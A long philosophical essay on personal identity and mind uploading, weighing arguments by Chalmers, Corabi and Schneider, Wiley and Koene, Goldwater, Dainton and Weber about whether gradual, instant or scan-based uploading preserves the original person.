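The first premise gets much of its appeal from imagining the scan from the inside. You lie down and then get up in the same body, while someone else wakes in the computer. Keith Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, argues that this description is circular because it uses "you" for the biological person from the start. In a neutral description, one person gets up feeling that the procedure has failed, while another wakes in the computer feeling that it has succeeded. Wiley sees no good reason to accept the first person's judgment over the second's.

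A pessimist might answer that only the biological person has an unbroken experience of being in one place. Wiley replies that identity does not depend on this. A child who falls asleep in the car and is carried to bed wakes somewhere new but is still the same person. Someone who puts on a virtual reality headset may suddenly seem to be in another place or even another body, and nobody thinks this threatens their survival. Wiley compares uploading to cell division, in which one cell becomes two and neither is the original.

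This is a good objection to relying on how the procedure feels. BioDave feels that he stayed where he was, and DigiDave feels just as convincingly that he moved, so neither feeling is evidence about who is Dave. But a pessimist does not need BioDave's testimony, because an outside observer can see that BioDave has the brain and body that Dave had yesterday. The sleeping child also keeps the same brain on the way to bed. Whether having the same brain matters is a question about theories of identity, and neither BioDave nor DigiDave can settle it by introspection.

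### Jumping through space

In *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), Corabi and Schneider give an argument for pessimism that does not depend on a second Dave. Ordinary objects get from one place to another by passing through the places in between. A person who survived destructive uploading would have to be in one city and then, almost at once, in another, without having travelled between them. Corabi and Schneider took this to be a strong reason to think that the original had not survived.

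In *Cyborg Divas and Hybrid Minds*, a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem*, Schneider and Corabi (2021) illustrate the argument with a man called Fernando. A machine scans and destroys his brain in Siena, and a computer in Washington recreates its connections. Only a highly abstract description of his neurons crosses the Atlantic, not Fernando himself. The distance is there to make the example vivid, and they think any gap would raise the same problem.

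Chalmers answered that some objects can move from one place to another without passing through the space between. Yale University moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century, and he imagined that it moved the moment someone issued a decree. It might even have been in both towns for a while, or in neither. We can also move an electronic database by copying it to another machine and destroying the original.

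Chalmers considered whether people, unlike universities, might be fundamental things, not built from anything simpler. But Corabi and Schneider meant their argument to apply even if materialism is true, in which case people consist of smaller things, as universities do. If people were nonphysical souls, there would be little reason to expect them to move as particles do.

Corabi and Schneider defended their pessimism in a 2014 chapter in *Intelligence Unbound*. As they later summarised their answer, a university is a conventional object, so its location and continued existence depend on social facts, such as its governors' decisions, whereas a human being is a natural object and cannot be moved by decree.

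This is a fair answer to the example of Yale. However, a psychological theorist can accept that a human animal never jumps and still deny that a person must go wherever the animal goes. Corabi and Schneider then need an independent reason to think that persons persist in the way animals and rocks do, which biological and psychological theorists already dispute. If they have such a reason, it also counts against the fission reply. Corabi and Schneider accept that an embryo that splits into twins has a "continuation" in each twin, a relation close to identity, but they deny that an upload is even a continuation of the original.

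It would also be strange if survival depended on distance. Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) reports an argument by Wiley and the neuroscientist Randal Koene that even a chip replacing a neuron sits a few microns from where the neuron was. If people can survive a shift of microns but not one of miles, there must be a limit somewhere, and a limit of, say, 93.264 centimetres would be absurd. Corabi and Schneider, who also reject gradual uploading, could reply that every gap is fatal. They would then have to explain why we survive when new molecules in our brains take up slightly different positions from the ones they replace.

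Weber thinks the important difference is causal. A thing that lasts causes its own later states through internal processes. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone put every grain back in place, Weber says, the result would be a replica, because too little of its state would come from the original statue itself. Similarly, when someone is uploaded from a scan, a scanner and a computer come between the brain and the upload. This gives a pessimist a better reason for suspicion than distance does, though a psychological theorist can still ask why memories must be passed on internally.

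### Types and tokens

The philosopher Charles Peirce observed that a page of English contains about twenty *the*s, although the language has only one word "the". The twenty marks on the page are *tokens* of a single *type*. Walker applies this distinction to people. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but we can still read the play because the play is a type and the manuscript was only one of its tokens. Walker argues that destructive uploading, in the same way, destroys a token of Dave but preserves the type.

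The distinction between types and tokens offers answers to several puzzles. If a computer runs a thousand uploads, they are a thousand tokens of one type, so we need not choose between them. BioDave has a better claim to be Dave than DigiDave does, because he is the same token as well as the same type. People hesitate to enter Parfit's machine because they would lose a token only to save three weeks of space travel. Walker thinks the loss could be worth it for a greater benefit, such as avoiding the stroke, becoming vastly more intelligent, or having a backup in case one's robotic body is destroyed.

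But Chalmers's twin is also a token of his type. If someone shoots Chalmers but not the twin, the type survives even though Chalmers is dead. Someone who asks "will I survive uploading?" wants to know more than whether their type will survive. Walker's answer to that person amounts to pessimism about survival, with a reason to upload anyway.

It is also unclear how much a person can change and remain the same type. Wiley, who likewise thinks that identity is more like a type than a token, holds that two copies become separate types as soon as their states diverge. By that standard, Dave's type would end with his next thought, whether or not he uploaded. A looser standard could make Dave at twenty and Dave at sixty tokens of one type, but then BioDave and DigiDave might also share a type after forty years apart, even if one had become a monk and the other a banker.

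The philosopher Jonah Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, uses a similar distinction to challenge uploading. As a child, he wondered how his father's fax machine could send a sheet of paper down a telephone line, and why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine sent only information, which the receiving machine used to print a second sheet. Goldwater argues that uploading works the same way, so a person can be uploaded only if the person is the information and not the brain that stores it.

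Goldwater compares a novel with a painting. A novelist who wants her book to survive will be content if accurate copies exist, even if the first copy burns, but a painter whose canvas burns will not be satisfied with a copy, however exact. His explanation is that a novel is an abstract object, which can exist in many copies at once, whereas a painting is a concrete particular, a single thing in one place. We could therefore upload minds only if they were more like novels than paintings.

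According to Goldwater, the leading theories of identity, including the psychological theory that goes back to John Locke, all treat people as concrete particulars. Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and taking the prince's memories with it. Goldwater compares this to posting a letter, and uploading to faxing one. Locke's story therefore gives us no reason to think we could survive as uploads.

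Goldwater also concludes that Chalmers's case for optimism is unsound. Chalmers argues that Dave would survive the gradual replacement of his brain, and that speeding this up until it is instant should make no difference. Goldwater objects that replacing a thing's parts is different from transmitting information to another thing, just as replacing the fibres of a sheet of paper one by one is different from faxing it. Surviving the replacement of our neurons would therefore be no evidence that we would survive a scan.

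Goldwater has found a gap in the argument. Chalmers uses "instant uploading" both for replacing a whole brain at once inside the skull and for starting a copy in a distant computer, which are different procedures. But Goldwater's division leaves out a version of gradual uploading in which the devices that replace the neurons are linked by radio to a computer elsewhere that does their processing. This method replaces the brain part by part and ends with all its processing outside the body, so Chalmers could run his argument on it.

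The claim that only abstract objects can pass from one piece of matter to another is also doubtful. A wave crossing a lake is a concrete particular, although the water it consists of changes as each patch disturbs the next. If people are like waves, they could in principle acquire entirely new matter without being abstract. But the comparison gives the optimist only limited support, because a wave does not vanish from one lake and appear in another.

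An optimist could also accept that people are abstract. Parfit thought it inappropriate to love a type as one loves a person, but Goldwater replies that people do love books and symphonies. Another objection is that abstract objects do nothing, whereas people cook and argue. Goldwater suggests that the body does these things on the person's behalf, much as someone who believes in souls can still say "I run fast" when only the body runs. He does not claim that these answers are decisive. Andrew Brenner's *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (2024) considers other things an uploaded person might be, including an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, and a pattern.

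Goldwater argues only about identity and sets Parfit's relation R aside, so his argument does not affect the fission reply. An optimist who accepts that reply can agree that an upload is a facsimile of Dave and still think that a conscious facsimile with Dave's memories, plans and affections gives Dave what he wanted from survival.

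## The argument that gradual uploading is survival

The argument from BioDave and DigiDave depends on comparing two people, but ordinary gradual uploading never produces a second person. Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job, until no biological brain is left after 100 months. He assumed here that the replacements preserve consciousness, so someone has experiences like Dave's throughout, and the remaining question is whether that person is still Dave.

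Call the original Dave₀ and the person after n months Daveₙ. The argument is then very short:

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If each Dave is the same person as the one before, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Applying this rule once takes us from Dave₀ to Dave₂, and applying it 99 times takes us to Dave₁₀₀. The first premise has to be that each Dave *is* the next one, because the rule does not hold for mere resemblance. Each shade on a paint chart may look the same as its neighbour even though the chart begins with white and ends with grey.

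Anyone who denies the first premise has to accept that Dave ceases to exist in some particular month. One per cent of a brain is about 860 million neurons, but people survive strokes that destroy large areas of the brain, and in Dave's case nothing stops working. If a critic insists that Dave dies in month 51, Chalmers can divide that month's work into ever smaller steps, as he did with the sudden loss of consciousness, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so we would then have to wonder whether losing one had already killed us without our noticing.

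### Heaps and borderline people

Philosophers call an argument of this form a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. The original argument removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and concludes that the last grain is still a heap. Nobody can point to the grain at which the reasoning goes wrong. Words like "heap" and "bald" are vague, with no obvious boundary, so small steps can take us across the boundary without our noticing. The surgeons may be taking Dave across a vague boundary in the same way.

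Chalmers acknowledged that his argument has this form, but the form alone does not refute it. For example, one step does not make Dave a different person, so he is the same person at the end of a long walk, and that reasoning is sound. We reject the argument about sand because we already know that one grain is not a heap. To reject the uploading argument on the same grounds, we would need a separate reason to think that Dave₁₀₀ is not Dave. Someone who thinks that a person needs a living brain has such a reason, but someone with no prior view does not.

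A critic who has a reason must still explain what happens in the months in between. Weber lists the main philosophical accounts of vague words. Epistemicists hold that the boundary is sharp but unknowable, so one neuron, perhaps in month 63, is the fatal one, but nobody could ever identify it. Supervaluationists hold that "same person" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, each with a sharp boundary in a different place. It is then true that some neuron is the fatal one, but not true of any particular neuron that it is. A third option is that there are borderline cases, so for a while there is no fact about whether the patient is Dave.

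Chalmers considered this third option and a related one, that survival comes in degrees. On the latter view, each Dave survives to a large degree as the next Dave and to a smaller degree as later ones. If each month preserves 99 per cent and the degrees multiply, Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ to a degree of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each month instead removes a hundredth of the original amount, he does not survive at all. The view does not specify how to calculate the degrees, so it needs much more detail before it can answer Dave's question.

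Both views are also strange from Dave's position. Suppose he knows that the patient will have a severe headache in month 60, and he wants to know whether he will feel it. If the answer is "to some extent", the headache will be just as severe and only whose headache it is will be in doubt, even though the answer seems to promise a milder one. According to Weber, we find this so hard to accept because we imagine our own future from the inside, where we can picture only having an experience or not having it. This limit on our imagination does not show that borderline survival is impossible. Weber adds that most natural things have borderline cases, and it would be surprising if we were an exception.

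Weber seems right about this, so the strangeness of borderline survival is only weak evidence against it. Borderline survival is also easier to accept than borderline consciousness, because someone definitely has the headache. But Chalmers also replied that he saw no reason to think the surgeons gradually kill Dave when we could equally say that he exists throughout. He argued that if gradual replacement is gradual death, then the everyday replacement of matter in our brains may be gradually killing us too.

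### What ordinary turnover proves

Most of our neurons last for life, but their molecules are constantly replaced. If replacing the matter in a brain were enough to kill someone, nobody would live for long. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Dave loses something just because his parts are replaced.

But few critics think that. The body replaces a protein with another protein, whereas the surgeons replace a cell with a chip. Goldwater observes that philosophers generally allow a material thing to change its parts only for parts of the same type. A river can exchange all its water, but it has to consist of water. Turner and Schneider's *Could You Merge With AI* (2020) describes an imaginary product called Merge, which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They point out that Merge is unsafe if *brain-based materialism* is true, the view that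 a person is essentially the material of their body and brain. Replacing parts of the brain with AI components over five years doesn't make it safe, because the parts are still replaced. A brain-based materialist can therefore accept ordinary turnover and still deny that Dave survives.

The rule about parts of the same type has exceptions. If a cottage's owners replace its thatch with slate and its timber frame with brick, one wall at a time, it can remain the same cottage. Petrified logs seem to support the rule, since minerals slowly replace the wood, sometimes preserving the shapes of its cells, and nobody thinks the tree is still there. But a petrified tree no longer does anything that trees do, while Dave₁₀₀ does everything that Dave did. How much a change of material matters seems to depend on what is changing, and we can't infer from the turnover of molecules in our brains whether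 Dave is more like the cottage or the tree.

Brain implants are a more difficult case for the critic. Turner and Schneider mention an artificial hippocampus, under development at the University of Southern California, that could help people with severe memory impairment form new memories. Hardly anyone would say that a patient died by receiving one. A critic who agrees has accepted some silicon in a surviving brain, and has to say how much is too much. One possible answer draws on Weber, who suggests that survival may be complete above some threshold, with borderline cases only below it. His threshold concerns how far a thing's earlier states cause its later ones, but a critic could hold the same view about the share of living tissue. A brain with one implant and an ordinary ageing brain would then both be far above the threshold, while Dave₁₀₀ would be far below it.

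Chalmers's answer therefore succeeds against the claim that replacement is harmful in itself, but not against the claim that a person needs living tissue. He cautiously concluded that insofar as we ordinarily survive over many years, we could survive gradual uploading too. This comparison will persuade people who already doubt that the material matters.

Some biological theorists can agree with him, because they hold that Dave is a living organism and that his brain is just one of its organs. Weber points out that on this view Dave could survive the replacement of his brain as long as the rest of his body stayed alive. He would be in danger only if the upload later left the body behind.

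Chalmers expected gradual uploading to convince most people both that uploads are conscious and that the process is survival. He thought the belief that it kills people would come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But Dave₁₀₀ would insist that he was Dave whichever theory of identity is true, so his family's conviction would be no more evidence of survival than of consciousness.

### One stream, one person

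Chalmers had another argument, which does not depend on adding up identities. Suppose that the procedure takes hours and that Dave stays conscious the whole time. Chalmers then reasoned as follows:

1. Dave's consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, because replacing one neuron or a small group of neurons does not disrupt it.
2. If consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout the procedure.
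3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives.

Suppose Dave listens to a four-hour opera during the procedure. His experience is continuous in the sense that he hears one note give way to the next, so the end of one moment and the start of another are parts of a single experience. To finish when the opera does, the devices have to replace about six million neurons a second. But that is fewer than one in every 100,000 of his neurons in a tenth of a second, so it is plausible that he misses no notes.

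This argument is less vulnerable to the sorites objection. In the 100-month argument, each step takes Dave further from his original brain, and a critic can say that the total distance kills him. But whether Dave hears one note flow into the next depends on what happens around those two notes, not on how many chips the devices have already installed. His stream of consciousness can therefore last much longer than any single experience in it without weakening the links between neighbouring experiences.

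The first step assumes that silicon can support consciousness, so those who think consciousness requires biology will reject it. The second and third steps are close to definitions, as long as the stream of consciousness does not divide. Wiley questions whether that stream, a succession of briefly experienced moments, is a sensible basis for judging cases of uploading at all. Someone who accepts that uploads are conscious but doubts that Dave survives should dispute the fourth step, because it is the only one that moves from a fact about experiences to a fact about who has them.

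In a later symposium reply, Chalmers wrote that it is not obviously inconceivable for a single stream of consciousness to have one subject at the start and another at the end. For example, if each of us had an immaterial self, perhaps those selves could swap places without interrupting the stream.

To describe this possibility without contradiction, Chalmers borrowed an idea from Parfit. If I remember a party, it follows that I was there. Parfit defined a *q-memory* as a state that is just like a memory and was caused in the right way by someone's experience, but that leaves open whose experience it was. Similarly, *q-continuity* joins experiences into a stream but leaves open whether they all belong to one person. Chalmers still thought that continuity might be our best guide to survival, but he no longer thought it clear that this guide could never be wrong.

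One self could replace another during gradual uploading, but that could also happen while Dave listens to an opera with his ordinary brain. The critic therefore needs a reason to suspect a change of person in this procedure in particular. Biological theorists have one, because they think Dave is the biological thing that carries the stream of consciousness, and the stream could pass to something else without him, as a baton passes from one runner to another.

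This position is consistent, but it implies that Dave died at some point during the opera, say in the second act, even though somebody heard every phrase from beginning to end. Most people will find that harder to believe than the fourth step. Their reaction is somewhat suspect, however, for the reason Weber gave about borderline survival. When we imagine the procedure from the inside, we picture ourselves hearing the whole opera, so we have already assumed that one person is there throughout.

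### Dainton and dreamless sleep

Barry Dainton built a theory of persons on the idea behind the fourth step. He argued in *The Phenomenal Self* that we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic psychological changes, as long as our streams of consciousness continue. Suppose Dave loses all his memories and acquires a different character while he has a toothache, which throbs throughout. Dave may no longer exist on a psychological theory, but on Dainton's theory he survives because his stream of consciousness, including the toothache, has continued.

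Dainton also used a version of gradual uploading to argue that people are not essentially animals. According to a review of his book *The Phenomenal Self* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he imagined a nonbiological device of similar size replacing each of your cells while you remained conscious. He claimed that you would survive but would no longer be a human animal. A biological theorist will reply that you would not survive, so the example illustrates the disagreement but does not settle it.

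The obvious problem for the theory is that streams of consciousness stop during dreamless sleep, yet the person who wakes up is the person who went to bed. Dainton answers that a person is a system of *capacities* for experience, which can last while unused. As Chalmers summarises the idea, experiences on either side of a gap are *C-continuous* if they would have belonged to a single stream had the systems in between been conscious throughout. If Dave sleeps from eleven until seven, his brain could have produced experiences at every moment of the night, and if it had, a single stream would have connected his last experience before sleep to his first on waking.

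Gradual uploading passes this test. At each stage there is a working brain, partly living and partly silicon, that is conscious or could be, so Dave would survive even if he slept through the operation. The brain's material makes no difference. The review quotes Dainton as saying that someone whose capacities are unchanged survives "even if one's brain has been turned into a lump of silicates".

Destructive uploading does not continue Dave's stream of consciousness. After a scanner destroys his brain and before a computer starts running DigiDave, the upload, nothing exists that could keep the stream going. DigiDave has Dave's memories, but his experiences begin a new stream.

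| What happens to Dave | If survival requires a living brain | If it requires psychological continuity | If it requires C-continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | He survives | He survives | He survives |
| New memories and character while awake | He survives | He dies | He survives |
| Gradual uploading | He dies | He survives | He survives |
| Destructive uploading from a scan | He dies | He survives | He dies |

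This combination of verdicts has an attraction that the other theories lack. If a scanner leaves BioDave unharmed, psychological theorists have to explain how Dave is related to two people at once. On Dainton's theory, BioDave is the only survivor because only his experiences are C-continuous with Dave's, not because he is made of flesh. Awret notes that Dainton saw his approach as resolving some problems with the more orthodox view descended from Parfit.

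Showing that Dave survives gradual uploading requires only the claim that continuity is enough for survival, but showing that destructive uploading kills him also requires the claim that nothing else is enough. Chalmers left open whether psychological links of the kind Parfit described are enough too.

Sleep also poses a problem for Dainton's theory. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that many people probably have the same range of possible experiences, so we cannot use that range to tell which of this morning's streams of consciousness continues which of last night's. Psychological theorists can appeal to the causes of Dave's memories, but Dainton wants to do without causal connections across gaps. The natural answer is that Dave's morning experiences come from the system that was in his bed all night. That answer seems correct, but it makes survival depend largely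 on a lasting physical system, and less on experience than the theory seemed to suggest.

Chalmers questioned the phrase "had they been conscious" in the definition of C-continuity, because staying awake might have changed the facts about identity. Suppose I blow out a candle at eleven and relight it at seven. If I had left it burning, the flame at seven would have been the one burning at eleven, but it doesn't follow that the relit flame is the one I blew out. Likewise, we can consistently say that one person would have lasted through a night spent awake, but that sleep ended one person and waking began another. Chalmers offered this only as a first reaction, and acknowledged that Dainton had thought about the matter more than he had.

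In the slow version of gradual uploading, Dave sleeps about 3,000 times over 100 months. Anyone who shares the doubt about sleep therefore cannot use continuity to prove that he survives, or that he would have survived the same eight years without surgery. The doubt does not arise in the fast version, in which he stays awake for four hours and listens to the opera.

### Assembly and duplication

Corabi and Schneider held that people cannot jump from one place to another, and they thought that gradual uploading, too, involves a jump. They said it happens at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data. Chalmers replied that gradual replacement has no such moment, and that if Dave changes location, he does so one neuron at a time. Halfway through, he would be partly in his skull and partly in a computer, much as a queue of people can be partly indoors and partly in the street.

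The reply is right about gradual *replacement*, but the objection does apply to a procedure that a customer might think is similar. Suppose tiny devices record Dave's neurons for eight years without replacing any, and a computer then starts an upload from the finished recording as his brain is destroyed. This is slow scanning followed by destructive uploading. There is still a dramatic moment at the end, so Dave gains nothing from the eight years.

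Corabi and Schneider also considered gradually uploading one person, Dave, to two locations. They argued that if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, it could do so in more than one place. But two separate people cannot both be Dave, so continuity would not guarantee that an upload was him.

Chalmers doubted that continuity is so easy to duplicate, because a gradual upload grows as a working part of the original brain. Suppose that computers in Oslo and Lima both take over the same 1 per cent of Dave's neurons. If only the Oslo computer's signals affect the other 99 per cent, the Lima computer is a backup and not part of the system. If both computers send the same signals, and either alone would be enough, it is most natural to treat Dave's brain and the two computers as one system with a spare part, like an aircraft with duplicate flight computers.

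The backup is a bigger problem than this suggests. Lima receives the same inputs as Oslo and computes the same results, so by month 99 it contains a model of nearly all of Dave's brain. It is excluded from the system only because nobody has connected its output, and it would be odd if that connection determined where Dave is. The surgeons could also connect both computers from the start and separate them at the end. Chalmers accepted that something like this might produce two independent people, each with a sort of continuity with Dave, and he treated it as a case of fission.

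Given that concession, the four-step argument must add that a single stream makes the later person identical to the earlier one only if the stream never divides. Whether the upload in Oslo is Dave may then depend on whether anyone separates the computer in Lima and leaves it running. Closest-continuer theories are hard to accept because they make identity depend on outside events in the same way. This dependence matters much less to someone who agrees with Parfit that we can have what we want from survival without identity.

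## Whether the speed of replacement matters

If Dave can survive an uploading that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he should not survive one that takes four hours. Chalmers used this reasoning to argue from gradual to instant uploading. Whoever survives a procedure lasting hours should survive one lasting minutes, and then one lasting seconds. The series ends with a procedure that replaces the whole brain at once.

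1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Both procedures destroy the original brain, so the conclusion contradicts the pessimist's argument from BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers had already defended the first premise. He claimed only a prima facie case for the second, which was that he could see no difference in principle between replacing a brain over a few seconds and replacing it instantly.

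The table shows how fast the devices would have to work, assuming that Dave has 86 billion neurons.

| Length of procedure | Neurons replaced per second | Share of the brain replaced in a tenth of a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | About 330 | Less than a billionth |
| Four hours | About 6 million | 0.0007% |
| One minute | About 1.4 billion | 0.17% |
| One second | 86 billion | 10% |
| All at once | – | 100% |

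The best argument that Dave would survive the four-hour version was that his consciousness would continue without a break. Chalmers conceded that this continuity is less certain when the devices replace large chunks of the brain from one moment to the next, as in the last two rows.

The final step, to instant uploading, also differs from the others. Speeding up a gradual procedure shortens it but never brings its length to zero, and something true of every member of a series can be false of its limit. For example, the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. Chalmers allowed that instant uploading might differ from all the slower procedures, though he thought this was not obvious.

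In practice, the limit is probably less special than it looks. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. If the devices replaced the whole brain in a microsecond, one neuron after another, the procedure would technically be gradual, but no neuron would have time to send a signal to a chip. If something important changes as replacement gets faster, it more likely changes before the limit, at the speed where old and new parts no longer have time to work together.

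The argument from gradual to instant replacement can also be run in reverse, so someone who is sure that instant replacement is death can conclude that gradual replacement is death too. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, goes further. He argues that we should have no selfish concern for a replica made by suddenly replacing all our matter, and that the ordinary replacement of matter in our bodies undermines our selfish concern for our own distant futures as well. Few people will follow him that far, but the link between gradual and instant replacement gives them no reason to start from Chalmers's premise that we survive gradual replacement.

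### The systems in between

Chalmers thought the pessimist's best reply was to deny the second premise by appealing to the intermediate systems, which gradual uploading has and instant uploading lacks. On this view, a Dave with 1 per cent silicon is followed by a Dave with 2 per cent, and so on, and each inherits his identity from the one before.

Many people take this view of the ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one by one over many years. It seems natural to call the result the same ship with new planks, and Chalmers found this plausible even if the work takes only days or minutes. But if shipwrights build a duplicate from scratch, the result is arguably a new ship. The reply therefore depends on a series of ships, each made mostly of the one before, rather than on speed.

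Chalmers warned against generalising from ships to persons. Once we know what happened to every plank, whether it is the same ship seems partly a question about how we use words. A museum and an insurer could answer it differently without either being mistaken. But Dave wants to know whether he will wake up, and nobody could settle that by choosing how to use a word. The warning removes much of the support for the reply, though intermediate systems might still matter in the case of persons for reasons unrelated to ships.

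Parfit had already applied the idea to the brain in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in reply to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had suggested that he was his brain. Parfit imagined that all his brain cells had a defect that would eventually kill him, and that a surgeon could replace them with healthy replicas. In one version, the surgeon performs a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting its replica. In the other, the surgeon removes every part first and then inserts all the replicas.

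Parfit accepted that the brain would last through the hundred operations, because each new part is joined for a time to the rest and so "wins the title" to be part of the brain. When the surgeon removes everything first, no new part is ever joined to the old brain, which ceases to exist. He compared this to a club of fifty people that can admit a new member only when forty-nine existing members are present. The club can replace its whole membership one person at a time, but if all fifty resign together, it ceases to exist.

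Even so, Parfit could not believe that the order of removing and inserting was the difference between life and death. He wrote that it might be if survival were like a sacred power that one priest could give another only by touch, but he saw no such further fact. He concluded that either identity is not what matters or he was not his brain.

His example separates joining from speed, since the surgeon could spend a year taking the brain out. But the two versions differ in more than their order, because when the surgeon removes everything first, the skull is empty for a while and nothing exists that could have Dave's next experience. Dainton, who thinks people last as long as their capacity for consciousness does, would have a reason to call this death. In a fairer test, every replica would take over at the moment its original stops.

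### Wiley and Koene's two series

Wiley and Koene (2016) use that fairer test as the middle step of an argument in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. They are responding to people who expect to survive slow replacement but think that scan-and-copy (destructive uploading from a scan) would kill them. Wiley and Koene argue that a person would survive either both procedures or neither.

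Chalmers varies the speed of replacement, but every case in his series takes place inside Dave's skull, while DigiDave wakes up in a computer somewhere else. Wiley and Koene close this gap by adding a series of cases that vary the distance. They also stipulate that every procedure produces the same physical network of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom. Scan-and-copy here means building such a network from the scan, not running a program on an ordinary computer. In the instant version, billions of tiny devices position themselves beside the neurons and learn what they do. Then someone flips a master switch, and all the devices take over from the neurons at once.

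The spatial series links this instant replacement to scan-and-copy. Even a chip beside a neuron is microns away from it, so both procedures move the neuron's function across a gap. Anyone who thinks only the longer move is fatal must accept either an arbitrary cutoff or a gradual blend. On a blend, a brain built at a certain distance might be 30 per cent Dave and 70 per cent someone new, and Wiley and Koene ask what it could mean to bring a fraction of a new person into existence. They also suspect that microns seem safe only because we cannot see them, and that aliens much smaller than us might draw the line elsewhere.

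They add that the tiny jumps in a single brain add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The arithmetic is right, since 86 billion jumps of 10 to 100 microns make between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. But the total proves little, because adding up the distances that the parts move doesn't show how far the whole has moved. If a thousand people in a crowd each take one step to the left, the crowd has moved one step, not a thousand.

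The temporal series links instant replacement to slow replacement. In Weber's account, the series starts at 1,000 neurons a second, which he says would take about 1,000 days by Wiley and Koene's estimates. Wiley and Koene's own examples are 10,000 neurons a second for 100 days and a million a second for one day, which imply the same total. The arithmetic is right for 86 billion neurons, which would take 995 days to replace at 1,000 a second. The number of neurons is less certain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the available data support only an average between 61 and 99 billion, which would take 706 to 1,146 days at the same rate.

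If survival depends on speed, it must again either end at a sharp cutoff or fade gradually as replacement gets faster. Wiley and Koene reject the comparison with heaps of sand because it assumes that the two ends of the series differ, which is the point in dispute. A link between identity and speed would also make no detectable difference to the finished brain, so they think the simpler theory leaves it out. They argue that people survive both procedures, but their argument is equally compatible with the view that both are fatal.

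The spatial half of the argument is fairly convincing, since nobody has explained why a metre should be worse than a micron. But the argument relies too heavily on the end product being identical, since Chalmers's twin matches him exactly without being him. Weber objects that Wiley and Koene seem to treat persistence as depending only on what the earlier and later things are like, not on whether one caused the other. They could answer that a scan does provide a causal connection, but whether that is enough depends on what sort of connection survival requires.

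### Immanent causation

Weber defends *selective optimism*, the view that we can survive gradual uploading but not the instant or scan-and-copy versions, though he quotes the philosopher Eric Olson as doubting that anyone holds it. The view seems to fit ordinary objects well. A tree can survive the replacement of its cells over many years, but replacing them all in an instant would give us a new tree. A car can survive having its parts changed one at a time, but if mechanics threw out every part and assembled the same model from new ones overnight, the owner would have a new car.

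It would be strange if speed alone made this difference. Weber thinks speed is only a sign of internal causation, which his rebuilt statue lacked. Philosophers call this *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. For example, a vase is round at noon because it was round at eleven. Transeunt causation occurs when one object acts on another, such as a cat knocking the vase off the shelf.

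If lasting requires enough immanent causation, an object could still survive the loss of all its original parts, because new parts become old. Weber gives the example of an object with 100 parts, each of which contributes equally to causing the object's next state. One part is replaced per unit of time, and a replacement counts as old after three units. After ten units, seven of the ten replacements count as old and three are new, so old parts account for 97 per cent of the causation.

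| Parts replaced per unit of time | Replacements after ten units | Still new | Causal work done by old parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 85% |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 70% |

(The paper mistakenly prints these levels as 0.97%, 0.85% and 0.7%.) In the last row, none of the original parts is left, but old parts still perform most of the functions. If all 100 parts change at once, the figure is zero. Weber concludes that gradual uploading slowly turns a single brain from flesh into silicon, while instant uploading destroys one brain and replaces it with another.

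To extend his conclusion from brains to people, Weber also needs the premise that a person survives only if one lasting piece of mental hardware supports their mind. He regards this as arguably the standard view of personal identity. But some defenders of psychological theories of identity think any causal route from earlier mental states to later ones is enough, including one that runs through a scanner. Weber accepts that his argument is not decisive and claims only that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual method.

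### When a new part becomes old

The model's results depend heavily on how long a part takes to become old. If a procedure lasts for time T and a part becomes old after time τ, the share of causal work done by old parts falls to 1 − τ/T, or to zero if T is no longer than τ. With τ at three units and T at 100, 20 or 10, this gives Weber's three percentages. For Dave, different values of τ give very different results.

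| A chip becomes old after | 1,000-day procedure | Four-hour procedure | One-minute procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| One minute | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 0% |
| One day | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |

The four-hour procedure might be almost as good as an ordinary afternoon or no better than a scan. Weber offers no way to tell which, because he assumes only that the time is constant and greater than zero.

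The passing of time alone can hardly be enough, since a chip that sat idle in Dave's head for a year would not become part of his brain. When Weber turns to uploading, he says the chips become old parts by taking an active role in how the brain works. This is close to Parfit's idea that something counts as a part because it is joined to the rest. If so, the time required would depend on how quickly the object works, and in a brain, where signals pass in milliseconds, a chip might qualify in well under a second. Weber can therefore answer the point about small aliens, because the standard depends on the object and not on the human observer. It also follows that a one-minute procedure might be nearly as safe as one lasting years.

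New parts can also take part in the brain's activity without gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons connect a chip alongside every one of Dave's neurons in a single step, so that neuron and chip send the same signals to the same neighbours and either would be enough alone. The chips and neurons work together for a month, and then the surgeons switch off all the neurons at once. Because the chips have had an active role during that month, they should count as old parts, and Dave would survive even though his neurons were not replaced gradually.

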